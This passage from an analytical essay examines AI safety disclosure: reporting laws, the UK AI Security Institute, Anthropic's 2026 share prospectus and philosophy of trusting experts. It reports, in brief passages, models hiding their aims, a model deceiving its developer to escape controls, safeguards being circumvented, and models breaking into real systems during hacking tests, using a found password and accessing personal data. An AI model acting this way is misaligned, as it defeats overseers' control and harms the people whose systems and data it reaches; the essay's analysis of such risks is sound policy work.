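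The White House relented in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, but they seem to start from the Politico story, which leaves out the three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out. On October 12 Narayan told Parliament that Britain had kept its access and that AISI was testing the latest models, "including Gemini 4 Argon", a Google model. His statement did not name an Anthropic model. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

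A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. They include the lack of compulsory incident reporting, of any legal power to obtain models, and of any power to restrict or halt a release. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The government is considering rules on reporting near misses as part of a cybersecurity bill but has not committed to any.

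### What companies must tell officials

Some legislatures have made certain disclosures compulsory. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California set up a system for reporting harmful incidents, since even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent all of them. Under existing laws, officials receive some information that the public does not.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Officials receive | The public receives |
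|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Safety framework; a report with each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents, within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Full model reports; reports of serious incidents; other documents on request | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk |

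Under SB 53, a large developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The developer must also regularly send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, which may be more capable than anything it sells. The state's public records law does not cover these reports. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incidents that does not identify the companies.

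The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify on that ground. It could still qualify if the model deceived its developer to escape its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. A company has to decide whether an incident qualifies before any official hears about it.

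New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act gives companies less time than SB 53 does to report most incidents, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee those companies. Officials there have not yet had any mandatory reports to act on.

The European arrangement comes closest to full disclosure to a regulator. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise to give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a detailed report on each of their most advanced models. The report covers the model, the risks the company examined, its test results and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. It has to publish a summary only to the extent that this helps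 to assess or reduce the risks, and it can leave out commercial secrets and sensitive security details.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act also applies to companies that don't sign. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

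Outsiders can hardly tell how often officials act on these confidential reports. If the AI Office reads one, asks for a better safeguard and gets it, there may be no announcement. Most of the official actions the public knows about did not come from these reports. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, followed a widely reported attack and did not rely on SB 53.

### Why a regulator might be the best reader

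Suppose the owner of the factory with the explosive chemical gives its cooling records to a government inspector instead of the town. The inspector understands them, can visit without warning and can order the owner to empty the tank. The townspeople might be much safer than if the owner had posted 186 pages of records on a website. If the duty to disclose exists to protect people, telling the inspector seems to fulfil it better than publishing the records would.

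An AI company can give a regulator facts that it would be reckless to publish, such as how somebody defeated a bioweapon filter, and trade secrets of the kind Anthropic cut from METR's November assessment. A regulator that receives the complete evidence does not have to guess what was redacted, and it can compare reports from competing companies that would not share them with each other.

Officials with the right powers can also look for things the company has overlooked. No reader of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report could have discovered the missing bioweapon filters, but an inspector could have asked for a list of every place where people use the models and checked each one.

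A regulator that can keep a model off the market or withdraw it is in a position close to that of the prescribing doctor, since it also has its own legal duty to the people at risk. People already rely on regulators this way for medicines, where officials examine trial data and manufacturing details that very few patients ever read.

This argument is strong, but it is about a competent regulator with legal powers. AISI can give expert advice, but it cannot compel a company to act or forbid it from acting. Sending a model to AISI is still valuable, because the institute can warn ministers and suggest fixes, but the company cannot then claim that somebody else controls the risk.

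### Access, staffing and politics

The events of September show how easily voluntary access can fail. At a House of Commons hearing that July, a committee chair had already complained that the United States had delayed British access to advanced models. In both cases the obstacle was a foreign government, and even an Act of Parliament might not have secured access. Britain could ban a company from selling an untested model to British customers, but it could not easily make an American company disobey its own government.

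Legal powers to obtain information are also of little use without people who understand it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has attracted skilled researchers although it pays less than the industry. Companies can still try to hire them away. An office that receives full reports from every major developer needs enough experts to read them properly before the next models arrive. If it files the reports unread, disclosure may do harm, because others will assume that someone has checked them. The SEC made a similar mistake with Enron when it left the checking to auditors and boards.

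Officials answer to politicians, who have goals besides safety. The British government hopes AI will make the economy grow, and the White House wants American companies and American systems to come first. Personal ties can matter as well. Matt Clifford, who had advised a prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying job with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of its science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest". The case shows how close the ties between the government and AI companies are, but it is not evidence that AISI goes easy on Anthropic, because ARIA does not test the company's models.

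Political control also has an advantage, since voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk on their behalf. But they need to know enough to do so, and even Parliament has had trouble questioning the institute. The committee that later produced *Guardrails for growth* asked to meet AISI in July 2026. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter to the institute's director, the committee's chair complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away.

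### When officials keep the findings to themselves

Some secrecy is justified. In December 2026 Burnham's office endorsed a US National Security Agency assessment that recent breakthroughs by AI companies could seriously threaten encryption, but that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that US officials also stressed the need to move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that some of the discoveries behind the warnings were unpublished. Publishing a way to break encryption before people had replaced it would help criminals. The officials still gave the public the most useful information, which was what to do and how urgently.

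People still had to take the officials' word that the danger was not imminent. Such trust is reasonable when a government has no obvious motive to mislead and its advice is cautious. It is less reasonable when officials privately conclude that a popular model is safe enough to stay on sale, because the public cannot see what risk the officials accepted or why. The business committee wrote that such decisions must rest with a government "accountable to Parliament". Officials can use a confidential report to make the decision, but Parliament can hold them to account only if they later explain it.

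Officials can publish the reasoning without publishing the dangerous details. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote a four-page letter to Burnham on November 29, and the Prime Minister's Office published it the next day. Officials could also publish their conclusions about each major model, including whether the company gave them everything they asked for. The public would then learn of a refusal from the government instead of from a leak to a newspaper.

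People in countries without an institute have no official reading these reports on their behalf. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, which leaves most of the world without one. After AISI showed in April that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, many other governments were "extremely interested" in learning from its work, according to the British minister quoted in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

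People in other countries benefit when a regulator makes a company repair a model sold everywhere. They benefit much less if the regulator only restricts sales at home or, as the White House did, asks for time to secure its own country's systems first. They also cannot vote out the officials who made that choice, so they depend on what the company or a foreign government is willing to publish.

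## Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus compared with its system cards

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering. Securities law applied directly to this filing, so the question of whether expert readers made it useful to everyone else doesn't depend on an analogy between AI and finance. The prospectus also covered many of the dangers that Anthropic describes in its system cards and Risk Reports.

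Companies register a share sale with the SEC on Form S-1, which consists mostly of the prospectus, the document for buyers. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June so that the SEC could review it before any sale. SEC staff can question a draft and ask for changes, but they do not vouch for the final version. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

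Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed on November 20. The public offering raised about $93.5 billion, and seven technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, paid another $26 billion for non-voting shares in a private sale (Anthropic, 2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the public offering for small investors.

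### What a risk factor is for

A risk factor is a warning about something that could make the shares a bad investment. The SEC requires companies to describe the important risks and explain how each affects the company or its shares. If the section is longer than fifteen pages, the company must add a summary of at most two pages. The warnings also protect the company, because investors who lose money will struggle to show that it misled them about a danger it clearly described. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to list every risk they can think of.

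The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They were 69,800 words long, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Meta's risk factors had 15,600 words when it went public, and those of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had 50,400. Anthropic's risk factors would take almost five hours to read at 240 words a minute.

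The word count is a poor measure of how much attention Anthropic gave to catastrophe, because many of the pages concern ordinary business problems, such as paying for the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power the company has promised to buy. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whom CBS News consulted for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, noted that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

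### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

The most widely quoted sentence in the prospectus begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies develop and run them without appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quoted the sentence in full, along with Anthropic's admissions that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons and that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

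Other passages concern Anthropic's control over its own models. The company warned that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Some models have become better at hiding their aims, which may make alignment harder to measure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also highlighted a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

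The blogger P. M. Carpenter found one of the more worrying passages on page 28 of the prospectus, where Anthropic warns that a flaw in today's models could pass into later ones and compound "in ways that may be difficult to detect or remediate". In *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, Carpenter (2026) was struck by how Anthropic then described the consequences, saying that its ability to release useful models "could be adversely affected".

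The risk factors often end this way. When Anthropic warned that its models might improve faster than its safety measures, it listed the possible results as safety incidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation and business. Ortutay quotes several more examples. The SEC asks companies to explain how each risk affects the company or its shares, not to estimate how many other people might get hurt, so these passages can sound callous.

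### The same dangers in two kinds of document

| | Share prospectus | System card or Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | People deciding whether to buy shares | Customers, safety researchers, officials |
| What belongs in it | Whatever a reasonable investor would probably consider significant | Whatever Anthropic's policy or the law requires, and anything else Anthropic thinks important |
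| Who checks it | SEC staff, underwriters and lawyers; auditors check the accounts | Anthropic, with outside evaluators for some parts |
| Who can sue if it is false | People who bought the registered shares | Mainly a state attorney general |

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 is much more specific about weapons than the passage that ABC News quoted, since it assesses known and new kinds of weapons separately. A safety researcher can examine the tests behind its conclusions and dispute them, while an investor may only need to know that a disaster could ruin the company.

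Some facts matter a great deal to investors and very little to the public, or the reverse. The missing bioweapon filters exposed everyone to some risk, but a reasonable investor might not care because their absence had cost the company almost nothing. An investor would want to know that some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, but this matters little to someone worried about an epidemic.

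The prospectus does disclose some safety failures, including that four of Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

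### Who can sue over a false statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement misstated a material fact, or omitted one that was required or was needed to keep the document from being misleading. They can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed the filing, the underwriters, and the accountants for the parts they certified. Buyers usually do not have to show that they read the document or that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but the other defendants can avoid liability by proving that they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement, in most cases after investigating it themselves. This gives them a strong reason to check the prospectus before it comes out. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

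Suppose the nurse from the earlier example buys 100 Anthropic shares at the offering price of $83, and the prospectus falsely states that the company has fixed a serious security flaw. The truth comes out, the shares drop to $60, and she sues. She can claim up to $23 a share, or $2,300, minus any part of the fall that the defendants can show had another cause. If she had paid $120 a share, the law would still measure her loss from the offering price.

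Section 11 would not help the seven technology companies, because Anthropic did not register the shares it sold them. It also would not help people who own no shares. If Anthropic had left the break-ins out of the prospectus, its shareholders might have had a claim under section 11, but the person whose information the model accessed would not have. Privacy law might have helped that person.

The nearest equivalent for a system card is probably in California's SB 53, which forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that has just raised over $90 billion. Anthropic is also now a listed company, so shareholders could bring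 a fraud case like the one against Basic if a deliberately false system card affected the share price. Such a case would compensate only shareholders, even if the false statement concerned other people's safety.

Strict liability encourages a company to mention a danger, but it can also encourage vagueness. A court could hardly find the statement "concerns have been raised" false if somebody has raised them, while an estimate of the risk would be easier to challenge. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undermine it.

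Anthropic's staff have been blunter outside the prospectus. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 percent. The State of AI, a website that reported this, argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss until it had to do so in a document its directors would sign. According to Nolan, Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The prospectus passages that she and ABC News quoted contain no such estimate.

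### What reporters, bloggers and analysts passed on

On September 29, before the filing, The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) described warnings from a draft. When the full prospectus appeared, national news organisations reported the existential warning within two days, often in the headline. The warning received much better coverage than the missing bioweapon filters had in August.

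Reporters tended to make the warning stronger. Anthropic had written in the prospectus that people inside and outside the company were concerned about sufficiently advanced AI systems in general. ABC News summarised this under its headline as "Anthropic says its products could pose" an existential risk, and Mills left out the condition about safeguards. Both versions may be closer than the original sentence to what Amodei and Hubinger believe.

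Mills called the filing "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read it closely, skipping parts he considered routine, and concluded nearly the opposite. He complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and downplayed both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The two writers disagree mostly because they compared the filing with different things. It is extraordinary compared with other companies' prospectuses but mild compared with Anthropic employees' public statements. Most news readers would get only the first comparison.

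Investment writers concentrated on money and control. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) listed five things that other readers had missed or mispriced, including that Anthropic's interest income exceeded its operating losses. None of the five had catastrophic risk as its heading. In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, who writes about valuing companies, expected investors to price Anthropic by measures such as annualised revenue instead of working out what it was worth, in which case few buyers had much use for page 28.

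By November 25 the shares had slipped below $83, and analysts were calling them "a steal" (Chittum 2026, *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’ as stock slips*). The following week Rob Oliver of Baird, an investment bank, began covering the company with a "buy" rating and a target 13 percent above the share price at the time. He called the company a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears" (MarketWatch 2026, *Anthropic's stock keeps rising*). Baird was not one of the underwriters, so it was not recommending shares it had just helped to sell. Oliver clearly knew about the fears, but someone who sees only his target price cannot tell what allowance, if any, he made for a catastrophe.

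### A second statement, for the public

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, argues that the prospectus covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but not the risks Anthropic's products pose to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Chakravorti proposes that the company honour that commitment by also filing a "Public Risk Statement".

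Chakravorti and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, which records how severe each one is, who bore the harm and whether a remedy exists. The examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on software, and a Kenyan worker with the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. Comparing the register with the prospectus would show what a Public Risk Statement should add. According to Chakravorti, the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills. A Public Risk Statement would report who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

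Brian Mulberry, a strategist at the investment firm Zacks, told the Associated Press that companies selling shares in the United States must already set out the risks "in a very clear way" so that people can decide whether to invest. One could argue that the prospectus informs everyone else too. It is free online, national news organisations reported its gravest warning, and section 11 makes it more credible than a voluntary report. Because Anthropic had to warn investors, many people have probably heard that it considers AI a possible threat to humanity. A further document might only repeat this to people already tired of warnings.

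Mulberry was talking about potential investors, though, who can respond to a frightening prospectus by keeping their money. Someone who never meant to buy shares faces the same danger whether or not she reads the warning. She needs different information, such as how likely the company thinks a disaster is, what it is doing about it, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The news reports told her that the danger existed but very little about these questions.

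Anthropic's Risk Reports already address such questions for catastrophic risks, so Chakravorti's proposal would add most on everyday harms, such as mistaken decisions and lost skills. The proposal has some weaknesses. The examples above are about AI in general, and Anthropic can hardly account for harms caused by other companies' systems. Chakravorti created the register that would serve as the benchmark, a connection that Fortune disclosed. Without a penalty for false statements, companies could treat a Public Risk Statement as marketing, as many sellers did with the FactSheets they gave to local governments.

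Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, already requires public benefit corporations to report at least every two years on how they have served the people they affect. But they have to send the report only to shareholders, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance everyone's interests. Chakravorti's statement would be much more useful than this report only if it had a plain summary and an official could punish lies in it.

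### Why the share price leaves out most of the harm

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but do not have to pay the company's debts. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, roughly as much as Anthropic, and has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt it and do $20 trillion of damage to other people. The shareholders' expected loss is $10 billion, which would take about 83 cents off an $83 share. Everyone else's expected loss is $200 billion. If the disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, everyone else's expected loss rises to $1 trillion, but the shares still fall by about 83 cents.

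The share price can even fall when the company does the right thing. For example, a safeguard might cost $8 billion and halve the chance of the disaster, saving other people $100 billion in expected damage but shareholders only $5 billion. The company's value would then fall by $3 billion.

A few weeks before the filing, Semafor published *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The risk of human extinction might not affect the choice between shares and other investments. If everyone dies, government bonds are worth as little as Anthropic shares, so the risk gives an investor no financial reason to switch from one to the other. It might persuade people to save less, but that would lower the price of most investments, not just shares in the company responsible.

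Lawsuits, regulation and lost customers can make shareholders pay for some of the harm to others, and a share price that reflects those costs gives managers a reason to be careful. This incentive is strongest for harms that are moderately large and easy to trace, such as a break-in at a named organisation. It is weak if a disaster costs more than the company owns or if nobody can prove which model caused it.

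Large pension funds have a broader interest in safety, because a catastrophe would also damage the other companies they own. Selling their Anthropic shares would not protect those holdings, so they would have to influence the company. They cannot outvote its founders, who hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The founders' voting control and the company's public benefit status leave them freer to spend money on safety when doing so lowers the share price, but outsiders cannot tell from the price whether they are doing so. The shares rose from below $83 on November 25 to about $120 on December 3, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported a new record. Investors had become more optimistic about Anthropic's profits, but the danger to everyone else could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

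## When relying on experts satisfies a duty to the public

The table applies the five questions to the eight cases. Each cell summarizes a lot of evidence, and some could reasonably be slightly more or less favorable.

| Case | Access | Capacity | Independence | Onward reporting | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors reading company filings | Filings, with penalties for lies | High, but often slow | Mostly good | Hardly needed | Good for later buyers, through the price |
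| Enron's analysts | Filings with key facts missing | Enough to raise doubts | Poor at the banks | "Buy" ratings | Little, and late |
| Doctors prescribing drugs | The maker's warnings | Trained for it | Own duty to the patient | Required, often incomplete | Good, through control of the drug |
| Press and bloggers on system cards | Published text | Uneven, short of time | Good | Wide, with caveats lost | Rare, mostly for users |
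| Indexes and watchdogs | Mostly published text | Good, but slow | Good, with some ties | Simple grades | More disclosure, little else |
| METR | Deep, on the company's terms | High, short of time | No fees, but needs invitations | Public, with redactions | Through persuasion |
| Government institutes and regulators | Voluntary or compulsory | Varies | Exposed to politics | Sparse | Good where the law gives power |
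| Readers of Anthropic's prospectus | Prospectus, with penalties for lies | Good on finance | Mixed | Gravest warning widely reported | For investors |

In every case some readers could understand the material, so the main problem was more often a lack of time than a lack of skill. Intermediaries also tend to have either good access or freedom to publish, but not both. Journalists and watchdogs can publish what they like but mostly see what companies have already released, while METR and the government institutes see much more but can publish less of what they see.

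The cases differ most in the last column. People who knew nothing about a disclosure were dependably protected only when one of its readers controlled something those people relied on. Traders move the price an investor pays, doctors decide whether to prescribe, and some regulators can take a product off the market, while the other intermediaries have to persuade someone else to act.

### Why laypeople need experts

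In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He thought such beliefs could be rational, because a layperson may have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, even if the layperson could not do the research, judge its quality or follow the explanation. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

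He concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads a little about an illness and then overrules the doctor will usually do worse than one who accepts the diagnosis. By the same reasoning, someone with no training who spent six hours on a system card would probably understand the model's dangers less well than someone who asked a good evaluator. Giving every citizen 319 pages to read would not help most of them.

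Hardwig was writing about what laypeople should believe, not what a company owes them. His account also requires a chain of trust to end with somebody who has the evidence. If a newspaper reader trusts a reporter, who trusts a blogger, who trusts a system card, only the company that published the card has the evidence, so the reader is in effect trusting the company.

Hardwig also limited his argument to claims that evidence can support. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a pathogen. Whether the model's benefits justify that risk is partly a question of values, and Anderson (2011) points out in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that scientists have no special expertise on values. An evaluator's opinion can therefore replace a citizen's reading of the test results, but not the citizen's view of which risks are acceptable.

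### Advice instead of documents

Even very clear documents may not help the public much. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, summarised the case he and Carl Schneider, another law professor, had made against laws that require companies to disclose information to consumers. People struggle with the amount of information in each disclosure and receive far too many disclosures. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests, but borrowers signing for a loan receive at least 50 forms, which can easily exceed a hundred pages. Nobody could read them all, even if each were excellent. In The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), the two professors compared people's attention to a common pasture that lawmakers have overgrazed.

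AI companies could easily publish more than most people would read. If nine companies each released four models a year, with a four-page summary for each, a conscientious citizen would have 144 pages to read every year about AI alone. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think people facing important decisions need good advice instead of a pile of words and data, according to *Too Much Information*, the Cato Institute's review of their book. An evaluator's short opinion, or even a letter grade, is closer to advice than a system card is.

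This supports relying on experts, but it does not show that a company can publish a long document and leave the rest to them. Ben-Shahar considers intermediaries largely a substitute for mandated disclosure and says they do not need it for their work. That is true of a restaurant critic, who can eat the food, but much less true of the experts the public needs to assess AI companies. Those experts need the companies to disclose information. For example, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can tell by questioning a model whether its maker obtained people's consent before training on their data.

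In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, legal studies professor Eric Orts replied that Ben-Shahar and Schneider had ignored disclosures that seem to work, such as fuel-economy figures for cars. He added that having to report on itself can make a company examine its own conduct. This could benefit people who have never heard of the report or its readers. It would also give a company a reason to write a careful report even if it expected few readers.

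### Accountability through the press and researchers

Bommasani and colleagues make a more political argument for intermediaries. They note that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to see a technology's harms, especially since governments have limited resources. They therefore want companies to disclose many things to the public and not just to officials. Thousands of outside evaluators are also willing to look for flaws in AI models, and many have backgrounds that are rare among a company's staff.

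Some scholars worry about "transparency washing", in which companies publish a lot of information without changing much. Bommasani and colleagues reply that public information lets governments, the media, researchers and civil society together hold a company to account. They add that this works better with clear standards and a definite plan for acting on what companies disclose. The 2024 transparency index fits this argument because the companies published new information after researchers asked them for it.

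The same report's history of tobacco is less encouraging. By 1954, published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The US Surgeon General formally did so in 1964, and the first compulsory warning on cigarette packs, a single cautious line, came in 1966, more than a decade after independent experts had found the link. The tobacco companies, whose own research had confirmed the danger, paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. So accountability through experts can work, but it may be too slow to help many of the people at risk, particularly if the company is spending money to confuse them.

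### Can regulation do the work of a price?

The nurse in the earlier example paid less for her shares because other people had read a filing. No similar mechanism protects bystanders from AI. If a blogger finds a serious flaw in a system card, the discovery doesn't lower anyone's chance of dying in an epidemic unless someone fixes the flaw.

The best reply is that regulators can protect people who learn nothing. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of California's building codes, which require stairs to be at most 7.5 inches high and at least 10 inches deep. People climb stairs safely without knowing that the code exists. Regulators also have an advantage over share prices, because they can take into account harm to people outside the company, which share prices mostly leave out.

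This reply is convincing for regulators that have enough power and staff. But AI differs from buildings, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. A building stays where the local inspector can reach it, while a model released in one country can harm people in another. A company that relies on its own government to protect everyone needs reason to think this protection extends to foreigners.

### Readers who have promised nothing

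The drug and asbestos cases suggest that a company should rely only on people who have some responsibility to those at risk. Most journalists, academics and bloggers have no such responsibility. A company might reply that it doesn't need anyone to take on that responsibility if there are enough readers. Suppose ten people read a system card independently, and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing a particular problem. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent.

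The number of readers may explain how quickly they found the hidden measure in the Fable 5 card. But readers of AI documents are not very independent. They have similar interests and little time, and many will start with the executive summary. If ten readers all stop after the summary, none of them will find a problem on page 150. Each may also assume that another has read the rest. A company can avoid this fairly easily by getting particular people to agree to read particular sections.

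### Experts who need the company's permission

Evaluators often depend on the companies they evaluate. Bommasani and colleagues report that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research on their models, so researchers who expose a flaw risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for independent AI evaluation.

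Funding can affect experts' conclusions even when nobody makes a threat. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may sponsor research on their most promising drugs, which could explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough that a reader should want to know who funded the research.

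One reply is that readers can allow for a conflict of interest if they know about it. Hardwig accepts that laypeople can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or acting in bad faith, and a layperson can often see a conflict of interest without understanding the science. METR's footnote about its worries over future access helps readers make this allowance, but it leaves METR just as dependent on companies for access. Evaluators without a legal right of access could at least ask for a multi-year contract that the company cannot cancel because of an unwelcome report.

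### When the experts disagree

Hardwig concedes that his advice is of little use when experts are divided. Laypeople then have to suspend belief or choose on some basis other than reason. Goldman was more hopeful, and he listed five kinds of evidence that might help a novice choose between two rivals:

1. the arguments each of them gives;
2. how many other experts agree with each;
3. what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications;
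4. their interests and biases;
5. their past record.

A novice can rarely judge a technical argument directly but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman considered this some evidence of greater expertise, though a skilled debater can create the same impression.

An expert's past record may be the best evidence of their reliability. Most people cannot check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but anyone in the right place can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. A past record is less helpful for catastrophic AI risk, because a prediction of catastrophe can be proved right only if the catastrophe happens. People can check smaller predictions, such as when a model will pass a certain test, but an expert who makes those well is not necessarily good at judging the chance of a catastrophe.

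Counting experts is trickier than it looks. Suppose Anna and Ben both call a model safe. Let *A* mean that Anna calls it safe and *B* that Ben does. To find out how much their agreement should change the odds that the model is safe, we multiply the starting odds by this ratio:

P(*A* and *B* | safe) / P(*A* and *B* | unsafe) = [P(*A* | safe) / P(*A* | unsafe)] × [P(*B* | *A*, safe) / P(*B* | *A*, unsafe)]

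Say that Anna calls 80 percent of safe models safe, but also 20 percent of unsafe ones. The first fraction on the right is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If we start with even odds, Anna's opinion alone raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. If Ben is equally accurate and does his own tests, the second fraction is also 4, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. If Ben repeats whatever Anna says, the second fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 80 percent. Goldman shows that the same is true if Ben only sometimes follows Anna, as long as he is as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right.

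Goldman holds that opinions that depend entirely on one another should count as only one. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof makes an illegitimate assumption. If someone chose to follow an expert after checking her record, for example, their agreement would seem to be some evidence of her reliability. Still, Goldman's warning applies to a lot of AI coverage. Ten articles that repeat the same sentence from a Risk Report should not count as ten opinions. A company that wants the public to rely on experts should let several of them examine the evidence separately.

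### How well can laypeople judge experts?

Anderson is more optimistic than Hardwig or Goldman, arguing that anyone with a secondary education and internet access can judge whether scientists are trustworthy. Her criteria are whether a person has expertise in the right field, has been honest, and responds to criticism from other experts. In one of her examples, a critic of evolution claims there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of them, from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the critic repeats the claim. Someone who knows nothing about fossils can see that the critic has not answered.

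Laypeople should then check whether the trustworthy experts agree, by looking for surveys of the research and statements by leading scientific bodies. Anderson tried this with climate change and found enough evidence in the first few results of a web search. In one survey of scientific papers, 75 percent endorsed or assumed the view that humans are changing the climate, and none rejected it.

Her method is harder to apply to AI. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus exists, and Bommasani and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely the most severe harms are. One of her warning signs is that an expert has no good reason for refusing to share data. METR could not share much of its evidence about Anthropic, and a layperson cannot easily tell whether Anthropic's reasons were good.

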